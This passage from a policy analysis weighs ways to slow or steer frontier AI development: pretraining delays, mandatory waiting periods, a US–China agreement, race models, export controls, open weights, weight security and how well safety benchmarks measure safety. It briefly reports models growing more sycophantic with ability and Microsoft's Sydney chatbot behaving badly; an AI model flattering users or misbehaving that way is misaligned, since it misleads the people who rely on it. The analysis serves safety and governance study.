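If 2.5 days out of 42 are lost, *r* must be about 0.94, so the new model would have sped research up by about 6%. If the model would have doubled the speed of research, the same delay would set research back 21 days. If all research stopped, the setback would be the full 42 days. Holding back a model therefore slows progress more later in takeoff, when each new model makes a bigger difference to research and extra time is probably most valuable.

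This simplification assumes that dangerous capabilities will come from a model after the delayed one. If the delayed model would have been the first dangerous one, it will arrive almost six weeks late. But the delay might hardly matter if developers can reach dangerous capabilities by giving existing models more reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher that way.

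The estimate also depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done with its chips. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have used the chips for later stages of training anyway. If so, it gave up less than six weeks. Another reader thought such a deception would be serious enough that an employee would probably expose it.

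Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because they are measuring different things. The delay moves the arrival date of dangerous AI by a few days, but it gives Anthropic's security engineers six more weeks to prepare for one particular model, which is its stated purpose. Anthropic also gives up a good part of its lead.

Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training each new frontier model, Anthropic would not use it for research into more capable AI. The essay suggests that a law could require 60 to 90 days. These waits are more effective than the single delay if companies apply them to every model during takeoff:

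| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months later, and about 3.5–5 months later |
| Slowdown in the United States alone | At most about a year, if China doesn't slow down |
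| International agreement | Years, and possibly decades |

The first three rows come from Lifland and the last two from AI Futures Project. Using the same model, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Both delays are more than twice as long as a single wait, because every generation of research has to use a slightly older AI model. They are still far shorter than the extra "year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in an earlier essay.

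Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14 days. Häggström had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and criticised Amodei's first essay for proposing to slow to 50 km/h when the driver ought to stop. After the second essay, Häggström thought 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50. Given the estimates above, this is a reasonable criticism of the size of the effect, but a company that has practised a short wait will find it easier to adopt a long one.

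A reader of StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic for not stopping alone. The reader argued that if things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and only a 60% chance when somebody else does, dropping out makes catastrophe more likely. Every developer that considers itself the most careful can make the same argument, and at least some of them must be wrong.

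### Slowing down together

Some people would therefore rather change what all the developers do at once. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that Kokotajlo and five co-authors had proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040. Their scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, depends on an agreement between the United States and China, which other countries with major AI programmes or a role in making chips would later join. As Kokotajlo explained to 80,000 Hours, it has four principles:

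- Governments forbid very rapid progress driven by automated AI research, so that AI improves at a more ordinary pace.
- Developers publish what happens in the data centres where they do research and training, while customers' conversations remain private.
- Companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability, so that no single project gets far ahead.
- If the agreement collapses, each side can destroy the computing power that the other has built since it began.

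The last principle addresses the overhang. Kokotajlo expects that by the time an agreement broke down, the world might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, and a renewed race would be correspondingly faster. Each country could therefore hold kill switches for its rival's new data centres, or the two could build new data centres in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. This would remove most of the spare chips, but not the knowledge researchers had gained in the meantime.

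Progress in this scenario is slower than in a race, but still fast. AI reaches the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s. By then the economy is roughly doubling every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work. The countries then pause at that level while they work on alignment, and the pause can continue until alignment is solved.

An agreement would move the arrival date much further than anything one company can do, but it is much less likely to happen. The plan's authors give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, the agreement delays it by ten years. A campaign that raised the agreement's chances by a tenth of a percentage point would then buy an expected 3.7 days, more than Anthropic's delay is likely to have bought. (In 999 cases out of 1,000, it would buy nothing.)

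The benefit could be large if the plan were carried out. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15%. That is 60 percentage points lower than the AI Futures Project's example of a 75% risk in a full-speed race, but only 25 points lower than the 40% risk under good American regulation. The value of an international agreement therefore depends heavily on what governments would do without one.

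Lifland and Amodei disagree about whether an agreement is necessary. Amodei thinks good choices can make the risks very small, and mentions international coordination only briefly. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland would pause as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate, and resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then go as slowly as America could without losing. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei responds to worries about China by saying that there are other ways to hold it back and that America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. That response supports a delay of months, but not of many years.

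Agreement in principle is easier to get than a slowdown. Goertzel (2026) reports in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed Amodei's September call to slow down. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

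An agreement could also do harm. Carlsmith worries most that international limits would give too few people power over AI, or give authoritarian governments an advantage. Plan A tries to avoid the first danger by letting each country regulate its own companies while the other countries check that it does. Carlsmith still wants people to try hard to gain the ability to slow down, but he thinks using it could do more harm than good even while some risk from misaligned AI remains.

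### Verdicts on three narrower targets

**The arrival date of powerful AI** is a poor target for a small funder. Later is probably better for someone who mainly wants to avoid catastrophe, but the overhang and the chance that less careful developers catch up make it hard to be very sure. At 70% confidence, the factor (2*q* − 1) leaves only 40% of the value that moving the date would have if the right direction were certain. The date is also hard to move. Anthropic held back its next big training run for six weeks and probably changed the date by a few days. Governments can move it by months or years, so they have more reason to consider trying, provided they also decide what will happen to the unused chips.

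**The time available near arrival** is a better target. Researchers would have models worth studying during the extra months, and a few months add little to the risks of war or misuse. The main doubt is that a rival may catch up at the worst moment, so it is less certain that more time is better for a country with a short lead. A funder could work on the length of the waiting period in a future law. Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, and Lifland wants longer. Arguing for 180 days in a bill that already contains a waiting period would probably meet less resistance than arguing for a pause.

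**The ability to slow down together** is the most promising of the three for the funder with ten million dollars. It is useful if alignment proves hard, and governments need not use it otherwise. Its value depends on somebody being willing to use it, and a government might use it too early or against companies it dislikes. The design can reduce that danger. AI Futures Project points out that a limit on computing power would apply to all frontier companies equally, whereas an official who judges each company's risk can more easily favour one of them.

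According to Kokotajlo, the first hardware for checking an international agreement would cost billions of dollars, which the funder can't pay. It could pay for a trial in which outside auditors check how a few willing companies divide their computing power between research and serving customers. The campaign group that wants to delay powerful AI would have a stronger proposal if it asked for that trial first.

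## Applying the tests to competition between developers and access to models

How much a company or country can slow down without being overtaken depends on how many rivals it has, how far behind they are, and how much of its work they can use. People who want AI developers to be more careful disagree about whether there should be fewer developers, a longer American lead, or fewer models that anyone can download. Each change reduces one danger and increases another.

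### The number of frontier developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, made a case for fewer developers with a mathematical model of a race to build the first very powerful AI. It works like this:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *µ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
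3. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

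In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *es* more to it than losing. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it is now *ε* more likely to cause a disaster. No team wants to change its choice when the gain equals the loss, so *es*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives

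*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if this is above 1. Doubling the number of teams can therefore halve the level of safety. Each team in a crowded race will probably lose, so it has little to lose by being reckless, but a shortcut improves its chances as much as before.

If every team knows everyone's capability, the result depends on the capability gap Δ between the top two teams. To overtake the leader, the second team must accept safety Δ lower than the leader's, and it gains *es* by winning. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to Δ/*e*, where overtaking is no longer worth the risk. Extra teams make the race more dangerous in this case because they tend to narrow the gap between the top two.

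In a third case, each team knows only its own capability, and the weakest teams take the most risks. The formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 2, so that luck in capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping all precautions:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
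| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Armstrong and colleagues argue that competition is always safest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a new reason to cut corners. OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other some of this information when they published their loss curves in 2026. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust required for an agreement to slow down.

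More teams can also reduce the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than precautions, a large field will probably include a team strong enough to win without taking risks. With *e* at 0.5 and *µ* at 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

These results depend heavily on three assumptions. The first is that a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to its worst enemy. If a disaster is worth −*C* instead of 0, the same reasoning for ignorant teams gives *s* = *µ*(1 + *C*)/(*en*). For the five bitter enemies in the table, the risk falls from 60% to 20% when *C* is 1, and to zero when *C* is 1.5. Developers who are really afraid of a disaster might therefore race quite safely, provided they don't underestimate how likely it is.

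The model also assumes that a merger only removes a competitor. If two real companies merged, they would pool their staff and chips, which might give them a long enough lead to be careful. This would strengthen the case for mergers.

The third assumption, that any outcome without a disaster is a success however the winner uses its power, matters most for choosing a target. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom separates the control problem, or alignment, from the political problem of getting the people who control an AI system to use it for the common good. The race model covers only the control problem. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) thought many people were right to fear that too few people would have the power to create such systems and choose their values. Forethought estimates a 14–25% chance that fewer than 20 people will control nearly everything.

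Having several developers doesn't guarantee that they will check one another. Bostrom points out that competition among human beings did little to protect the other human-like species that once existed, and that similar AI systems may all have the same flaw. A world with many independent powers might also be unable to stop one of them from releasing an engineered microbe. Bostrom therefore thinks someone can oppose rule by a small group and still want a single body able to settle global disputes, since such a body could represent a great many people.

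How much a merger lowers the risk of disaster depends on how many developers there are. With ignorant teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, going from six teams to five lowers the risk by only 3 percentage points. Going from three to two lowers it by 17 points, and going from two to one lowers it by 50. The exact percentages mean little, but the pattern is a problem for supporters of mergers, because the mergers that reduce risk most also concentrate power most.

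The number of developers is a poor target for most funders. Only governments and the companies themselves can change it much, and reducing it is about as likely to do harm as good. It makes sense to want fewer developers if one is confident that courts, voters or an international body could control the last one or two, and to want to keep several otherwise.

Enmity is a better target, because lowering it reduces the risk in all three cases without changing the number of developers. Bostrom suggests rivals could own shares in one another, run joint research ventures or pledge to collaborate. Companies that would profit from each other's success have less reason to cut corners to win. A funder could pay for the legal work on such an arrangement, though the companies would have to want it.

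### One country's lead over another

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China and restricts sales of the machines needed to make them. These export controls have greatly held back China's computing capacity. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, examines a site in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. It uses the cooling equipment visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings can supply to computers, and Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips are inside.

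Cottier and Bye estimate that the Horinger site has as much computing capacity as 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022, though the true figure could easily be from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is still one of the largest in China. Of the other leading sites they examined, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed it.

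Figures for chip production show an even wider gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor. In 2025 it relied heavily on foreign parts it had stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI assumes this stock will run out in 2026.

Chinese companies have partly made up for the controls by renting chips abroad, which is the kind of reaction that *r* represented in the movability formula. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report, estimates that the computing power they rent from foreign data centres this year is equivalent to a million H100s, more than Huawei's entire production. In November the American government tried to stop this. According to Associated Press' *Trump administration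 moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), foreign data centres with Chinese customers must now identify who is using their chips, and chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, face extra licensing requirements.

A government could also quickly give away this advantage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million H200s, a more advanced Nvidia chip, in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

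The controls have had less effect on the lead in models. Although Nvidia makes about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, the AI Futures Project put America's lead at only four to eight months. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, explains that Chinese developers kept up with smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models, and that American companies and officials moved to block all three in November. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap may reach nine months.

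#### Whether a lead buys caution

A few months' difference in a developer's lead could matter a lot. Bostrom gives the example of a control method that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI system is ready. A developer with an eight-month lead could do this work and stay ahead, but one with a four-month lead would have to either skip the work or lose its lead.

The country behind also has a choice to make. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled both sides to find out whether a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each country's own interest. Two countries each decide whether to race or to pause. Their decisions depend on four variables:

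- The *capability gap* Δ is how far the leader is ahead.
- The *winner's advantage* *W* runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1 to a country, and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*.
- The *cost of uncontrolled superintelligence* *C* uses the same scale, and both countries pay it, whoever builds the system. It can be greater than 1, so a catastrophe can be much worse than losing.
- *Technological uncertainty* *σ* is how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less a lead guarantees victory.

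If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/*σ*)). A country that races against one that pauses gains the equivalent of 0.15 units of capability. But if a racing country wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure Roussel and colleagues based on surveys of AI researchers. A country that pauses and wins causes no catastrophe.

Each country prefers to pause if *C* is high enough. The formulas give these minimum values of *C*, with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1 unless the table shows otherwise:

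| Situation | Leader pauses if the laggard does | Laggard pauses if the leader does | Leader pauses even if the laggard races | Laggard pauses even if the leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries level | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Lead of 0.2 | 0 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 16.4 |
| Level, *σ* = 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Level, *W* = 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

When the countries are level and *C* is below 1.6, both race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. If *C* is above 8.9, both pause, which they call Safe Harmony. Between those values, in a situation called Trust, each country will pause if it expects the other to and race if it doesn't.

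A lead makes the leader more cautious and the laggard less cautious. If the lead is 0.2 and *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. If *C* is above 3.6, both countries pause. They don't need to trust each other, because the leader will pause whatever the laggard does.

For example, if *C* is 2.5, level countries could both pause and avoid the risk entirely, while a lead of 0.2 would rule that out. But if level countries didn't trust each other, both would race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe. With the lead, only the country behind races, and it wins 38% of the time, so the chance of catastrophe is about 6%. Being level is therefore safer only if the countries have more than a 62% chance of agreeing to pause. The plan for an international agreement described in the last section puts the chance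 of that agreement, or something like it, at 5–20%, which would make the lead safer.

This result favours a longer lead, but there are reasons to give it less weight. Export controls that lengthen the lead may also make the countries more hostile. If they raised *W* from 0.7 to 1 and the lead from 0 to 0.2, the *C* at which the laggard would join a pause would rise from 0.8 to 3.6. A country that "pauses" in this model can still win, so the results apply better to slow, perfectly safe development than to a ban on building superintelligence, under which the leader would have to give up its chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real countries would make a series of decisions, not one, and that the loser might go on to build its own system.

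They also argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments set up from 2023. This is evidence that more people are worried, but it doesn't measure how much of a lead a government would give up. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Even so, they accept that the conditions under which both countries would pause seem limited at present.

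Someone who mainly fears an uncontrolled AI system probably has reason to want a longer lead for the more careful country, and governments have shown that they can change the length of that lead. But the case for a longer lead depends on whether near-equal rivals would agree to slow down. If they probably would, a longer lead might prevent that agreement. Someone who fears domination by the leading country has a separate reason to oppose a long lead, because that country could use the extra time to make its advantage permanent.

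A lead does nothing for safety if the leader uses it only to get further ahead, which is the conflict between caution and competition that Karnofsky describes. A funder with ten million dollars can hardly change how many chips reach China, but it could campaign for a law requiring American developers to use part of any lead for safety work. Such a law would make a lead more likely to result in caution.

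### Publishing model weights

A developer that publishes its weights lets its rivals share its progress. In 2017, when leading companies still published most of their research, Bostrom asked whether such openness was good for the world. He mostly considered scientific ideas and source code, and expected that developers would still differ mainly in their access to computing power and data. Publishing weights shares more, because it gives rivals the result of all the computing that went into training.

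Bostrom thought the most serious drawback of openness was that it would narrow the gap between the leading developers in the final stages of the race. A leader with many close rivals can't pause or use a safety measure that makes its system slower. The more rivals there are, the more likely at least one is to go ahead without safeguards. He also expected openness to make AI arrive sooner, but only modestly.

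Open models from rival developers are already close behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models take to match earlier scores by closed ones. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, a longstanding advocate of open software, put the gap at about four months in September. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found a longer gap on cybersecurity.

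#### Misuse, scrutiny and power

The gap between the release of a closed model and an equally capable open one gives defenders time to prepare for misuse. Suppose a new closed model can find flaws in banking software, and the banks need five months to repair them. The banks finish in time if the open model appears after six or seven months, but if it appears after three, criminals have two months to exploit the flaws. Closed models can be misused too, but their developers can refuse requests, ban accounts and correct mistakes, which is impossible once the weights are public.

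However, outsiders can study an open model without its developer's permission. Bostrom thought this might help safety work more than other research, because it is easier to fool oneself about whether a system is safe than about whether it works, and because outsiders may care more about the public good than about the company's success. But weights alone give only a partial view. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A closed developer could let selected researchers study both its weights and its data, which would allow closer scrutiny without releasing the model publicly.

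The argument about power is harder to answer in this way, because a company can withdraw the access it grants. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks a few proprietary systems controlling what everyone reads and watches would be much more dangerous than any imagined catastrophe from the misuse of open ones. Elon Musk gave a similar reason for founding OpenAI, saying that if everyone had AI, no small group could use it to dominate the rest.

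Whether openness spreads power depends on what else is scarce. If computing power is scarce, Bostrom expects open research to leave influence roughly with those who already have wealth and political power. If everyone has plenty of chips and needs only one last idea, openness could let a small group that finds the idea take control of the future. Openness today also doesn't guarantee openness later, since a company can stop publishing once its models become valuable enough.

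Publishing a model that is no more capable than existing open models adds little danger and is probably good. If a frontier model could help someone cause mass casualties, a funder who fears catastrophe should prefer that the developer wait to publish it. The decision depends on whether one believes defenders can keep up with attackers when both have the same model. If they can, openness spreads power with little risk. If attackers have a lasting advantage, even a few malicious users could do enough harm to outweigh the benefits to everyone else.

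A general ban on publishing open models would be hard to achieve. Mozilla reports that Washington debated one in 2026 and decided against it, and an American law would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing. As Moonshot's cuts to hacking skill showed, one company's restraint also achieves little if another open model is almost as capable. Influencing how long developers wait before publishing is more promising than trying to stop them from publishing at all. A funder could pay evaluators to test the strongest open models before release and warn the makers of vulnerable software, so that defenders can make use of a delay of a few weeks. Developers might accept this more readily than a ban because they could still publish. However, the delay only helps if nobody steals the model before its release.

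## Applying the tests to security, safety research, risk awareness and the ability to stop

A thief who copies a model's weights can ignore waiting periods, export controls and agreements to slow down, so better security protects many other measures. People who disagree about speed and competition often agree on improving security, doing safety research, raising awareness of the risk, and gaining the ability to stop AI development if necessary.

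### Security of model weights

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, model theft lets more organisations compete at the frontier, which intensifies the race and makes a coordinated pause harder to arrange. Theft can also take away a developer's time for safety work. In Bostrom's example, a developer with an eight-month lead could spend six months on a control method, but not if a rival steals its model. Cutting the chance of theft from 50% to 30% would raise the developer's chance of finishing that work with its lead intact from 50% to 70%.

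Much of the burden of security is inconvenience. Suppose a model's weights fill a terabyte. At a gigabit per second, someone could copy them out of a data centre in a little over two hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, the copy takes nine days, which gives security staff time to notice. But the limit also slows legitimate traffic. It allows only a few hundred short answers to customers each second, too few for a popular service, and researchers would wait days to move large files between sites. Restricting which employees can access the weights slows research in a similar way.

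Developers have less reason to pay for protection against a determined government than against ordinary thieves, since much of the harm from theft by a government would fall on other people. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* predicts that companies will build advanced systems before they can keep determined governments out. Ten million dollars won't secure a frontier developer's data centres, but it could pay for expert teams to attempt break-ins, or for security designs that several companies share.

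The main doubt about direction is that security might entrench the leading companies. If good protection costs $200 million a year, that is 1% of the budget of a company that spends $20 billion a year but 20% for one that spends $1 billion. A law requiring that protection of every developer could drive smaller ones out. A company could also cite security as a reason to turn away inspectors.

Lawmakers can avoid most of this by covering only models whose theft would be dangerous, and by letting inspectors examine a model on the developer's own machines. Theft is also a poor remedy for concentrated power, because the thieves most able to get past good defences work for governments, which are already powerful.

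Someone who hopes that countries will deter one another has a different reason to doubt that stronger security is better. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a scenario in which AI development stays slow because rival governments threaten to sabotage each other's projects. Security then has to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for governments to see what their rivals are doing and interfere. The document calls this strategy reckless. Even someone who favours it can support protecting weights from copying, since that doesn't require hiding a data centre or shielding its power supply.

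Stronger protection of the newest models against theft by governments is clearly desirable and would probably have a large effect, but a funder would find it hard to improve that protection much.

### Safety research and its side effects

Safety research can make a system safer directly. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that it can make safety features cheaper, so a company in a hurry is more likely to include them. They judge each method by how it changes the balance between safety and capability, because safety research can also affect capability.

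Suppose a model scores 60 on a safety test and 70 on a test of general ability, and that models usually gain *β* points of safety with each point of ability. If a method adds Δ*S* points of safety and Δ*C* points of ability, it has improved safety beyond ordinary progress by

Δ*S* − *β*Δ*C*.

With *β* at 1, a method that raises safety from 60 to 70 and leaves ability at 70 scores 10 points. A method that also raises ability to 80 scores 0. Hendrycks and Mazeika also speak of a safety-capabilities ratio, but a literal ratio would count the second method as a slight improvement, since 70/80 is more than 60/70.

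Some researchers object that they need more capable models in order to study the problems that matter most. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that there are plenty of neglected problems to work on already, and that the rest of the field will supply the capable models anyway. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* offers some evidence for this. It used a language model to classify 477 papers and posts on AI safety from 2019 to 2025:

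- In 2.7% of them, the central result depended on frontier capability.
- In 33%, better models strengthened a result that weaker models could also establish.
- In 64%, the researchers needed no model at all, or one well behind the frontier.

The share of works that depended on the frontier was higher among the most-cited quarter (7.3%) and in research on controlling and monitoring AI (8.9%). None of the 43 theoretical works depended on it. So a pause would slow some kinds of safety research much more than others. The count can't show what researchers would have discovered if AI had advanced more slowly.

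#### What safety tests measure

The balance is only as reliable as the tests it is based on. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether safety scores just rise with general ability. For 26 chat models, they found the combination of ordinary test scores that differed most between models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's ability score. They then compared the models' ranking by ability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and a negative correlation means that more able models tend to be less safe on that test.

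| Safety test | What a good score requires | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| BBQ, clear questions | Answering correctly when the text gives the answer | 77% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when it doesn't | −37% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −50% |
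| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −67% |

TruthfulQA tracks ability more closely than ordinary ability tests track one another on average, since their average correlation was 67.5%. More capable models may really repeat fewer misconceptions, but if so, they are improving without help from safety funders. Reducing sycophancy is a better use of those funders' money, because ordinary progress was making these models more sycophantic.

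A low correlation doesn't prove that a test measures safety. Desai, Truong and colleagues ranked 53 models on 56 tests in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) and found that safety tests with the same label were often only weakly correlated. Accuracy on BBQ, which is supposed to measure bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. It was also often the only measure of bias that companies reported for recent models, despite Ren and colleagues' warning about this kind of score.

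Tests for AI agents have similar problems. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, in which a model reads records of agents' actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. Unsafe records make up 52.7% of the test, so a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them, and 52.7% of its warnings are correct. The headline score is the harmonic mean of those two rates, so the program scores 0.69 (2 × 0.527/1.527), higher than five of the 21 real models. Among 18 models that took three of the agent tests, Llama-3.1-8B was the least willing or able to complete harmful tasks, but the worst at recognising harmless records as harmless.

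Even the link with ability can depend on which models someone tests. The correlation between recognising harmless records and general knowledge was 0.85 in Wang and colleagues' first nine models, but only 0.16 with 20 models.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) uses a stricter design. In this experiment, AI systems develop fixes for known alignment failures and can improve them against three to five tests of each failure. A further test, which the systems never see, shows whether a fix works more widely. The experimenters also measure each fix's effect on three tests of general ability, to catch fixes that damage the model. Researchers could use the same scores to check whether a fix makes the model more capable.

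#### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI because he thought researchers needed to try basic alignment methods before they could make progress on harder ones. OpenAI then used it in ChatGPT, which attracted a lot of money and attention to AI.

In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Oliver Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the extra money was going to companies that aimed directly at powerful AI. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would be at least four to eight weeks. Christiano expected that training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well, in which case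 RLHF made little difference.

Habryka later pointed to Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that behaved so badly in early 2023 that he considered it commercially unviable. If Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF, the alternatives to RLHF were worse than Christiano supposed. But the claim that Microsoft skipped RLHF was an outsider's guess.

If each year of delay adds one percentage point to the chance of avoiding catastrophe, eight weeks add about 0.15 points. On Habryka's figures, RLHF would then have been worth developing if its safety benefits exceeded those 0.15 points plus any harm from drawing Google and Microsoft into a race. Nobody has measured the benefits well enough to say whether they did.

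Safety research as a whole probably speeds up AI progress only slightly. Suppose one AI researcher in ten works on safety, and each advances capability a tenth as much as if they worked on it directly. Together they would make AI progress about 1% faster, or less than four days a year. The speed-up would do more harm if some safety work has to happen in sequence. Doubling the number of researchers won't produce a theory in five years if it needs ten years of successive discoveries, so lost time can matter even when a method helps safety more than capability.

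#### AI that does alignment research

By 2026 people were having a similar argument about whether to make AI better at the skills that alignment research needs, such as philosophy. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* warns that training models to reason about messy questions would probably also make them better at AI research. Asking a model to "think step by step", which once looked like a harmless way to get better answers, also motivated new training methods.

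One commenter replied that skills can be quite separate. Someone could teach a model Ainu, a language with very few speakers, without making it much better at anything else. The commenter also thought companies were pushing general research ability so hard that outsiders could add little to it. This makes side effects less worrying, but it also means outsiders should choose skills the companies would otherwise neglect. Moral philosophy might be one of these, but running experiments faster would not.

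A more basic objection concerns who adopts the results. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that without regulation, reckless developers will skip new safety methods and pull ahead of the cautious ones who slow down to use them. This is a serious problem for methods that make a system slower or more expensive, but much less so for research that reduces these drawbacks, since even a reckless company may accept a precaution that has almost none.

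"More safety research" is therefore still too broad a target in 2026. The direction to push is fairly clear for work that makes models safer than ordinary progress would and that companies can adopt cheaply. A funder can also increase the amount of this work, because ten million dollars pays for several small teams. It is harder to know how much their work will reduce the risk of catastrophe, because many tests measure safety poorly.

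### Awareness of risk

Much of the American public is already worried about AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that 64% of adults held that view and only 8% thought development was too slow. A campaign to raise general concern therefore has limited room to increase it. What worried people know and do may matter more, since telling a pollster that one is somewhat concerned takes no effort.

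Stein-Perlman warned that advocacy may convey AI's power better than its danger, and this is the main risk with officials. Suppose each legislator who understands the danger adds 0.02 percentage points to the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and each who learns only about AI's power subtracts 0.03. Briefings then help only if more than 60% of the legislators they influence understand the danger. If 20 of 30 do, the chance rises by 0.1 points, but if only 15 do, it falls by 0.15 points. An institute could test its briefings on a few staff members and ask them a week later what they remembered.

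It is less clear how often concern changes decisions. AI development kept accelerating even though many AI researchers said in surveys that it might destroy humanity. Stein-Perlman mentions a demonstration of how people could misuse AI built for drug discovery. It seemed like a strong candidate for a wake-up call, but Stein-Perlman knew of no changes that resulted. Companies have sometimes made modest changes in response to their concerns, as when Moonshot cut its model's hacking skill and Anthropic delayed a training run.

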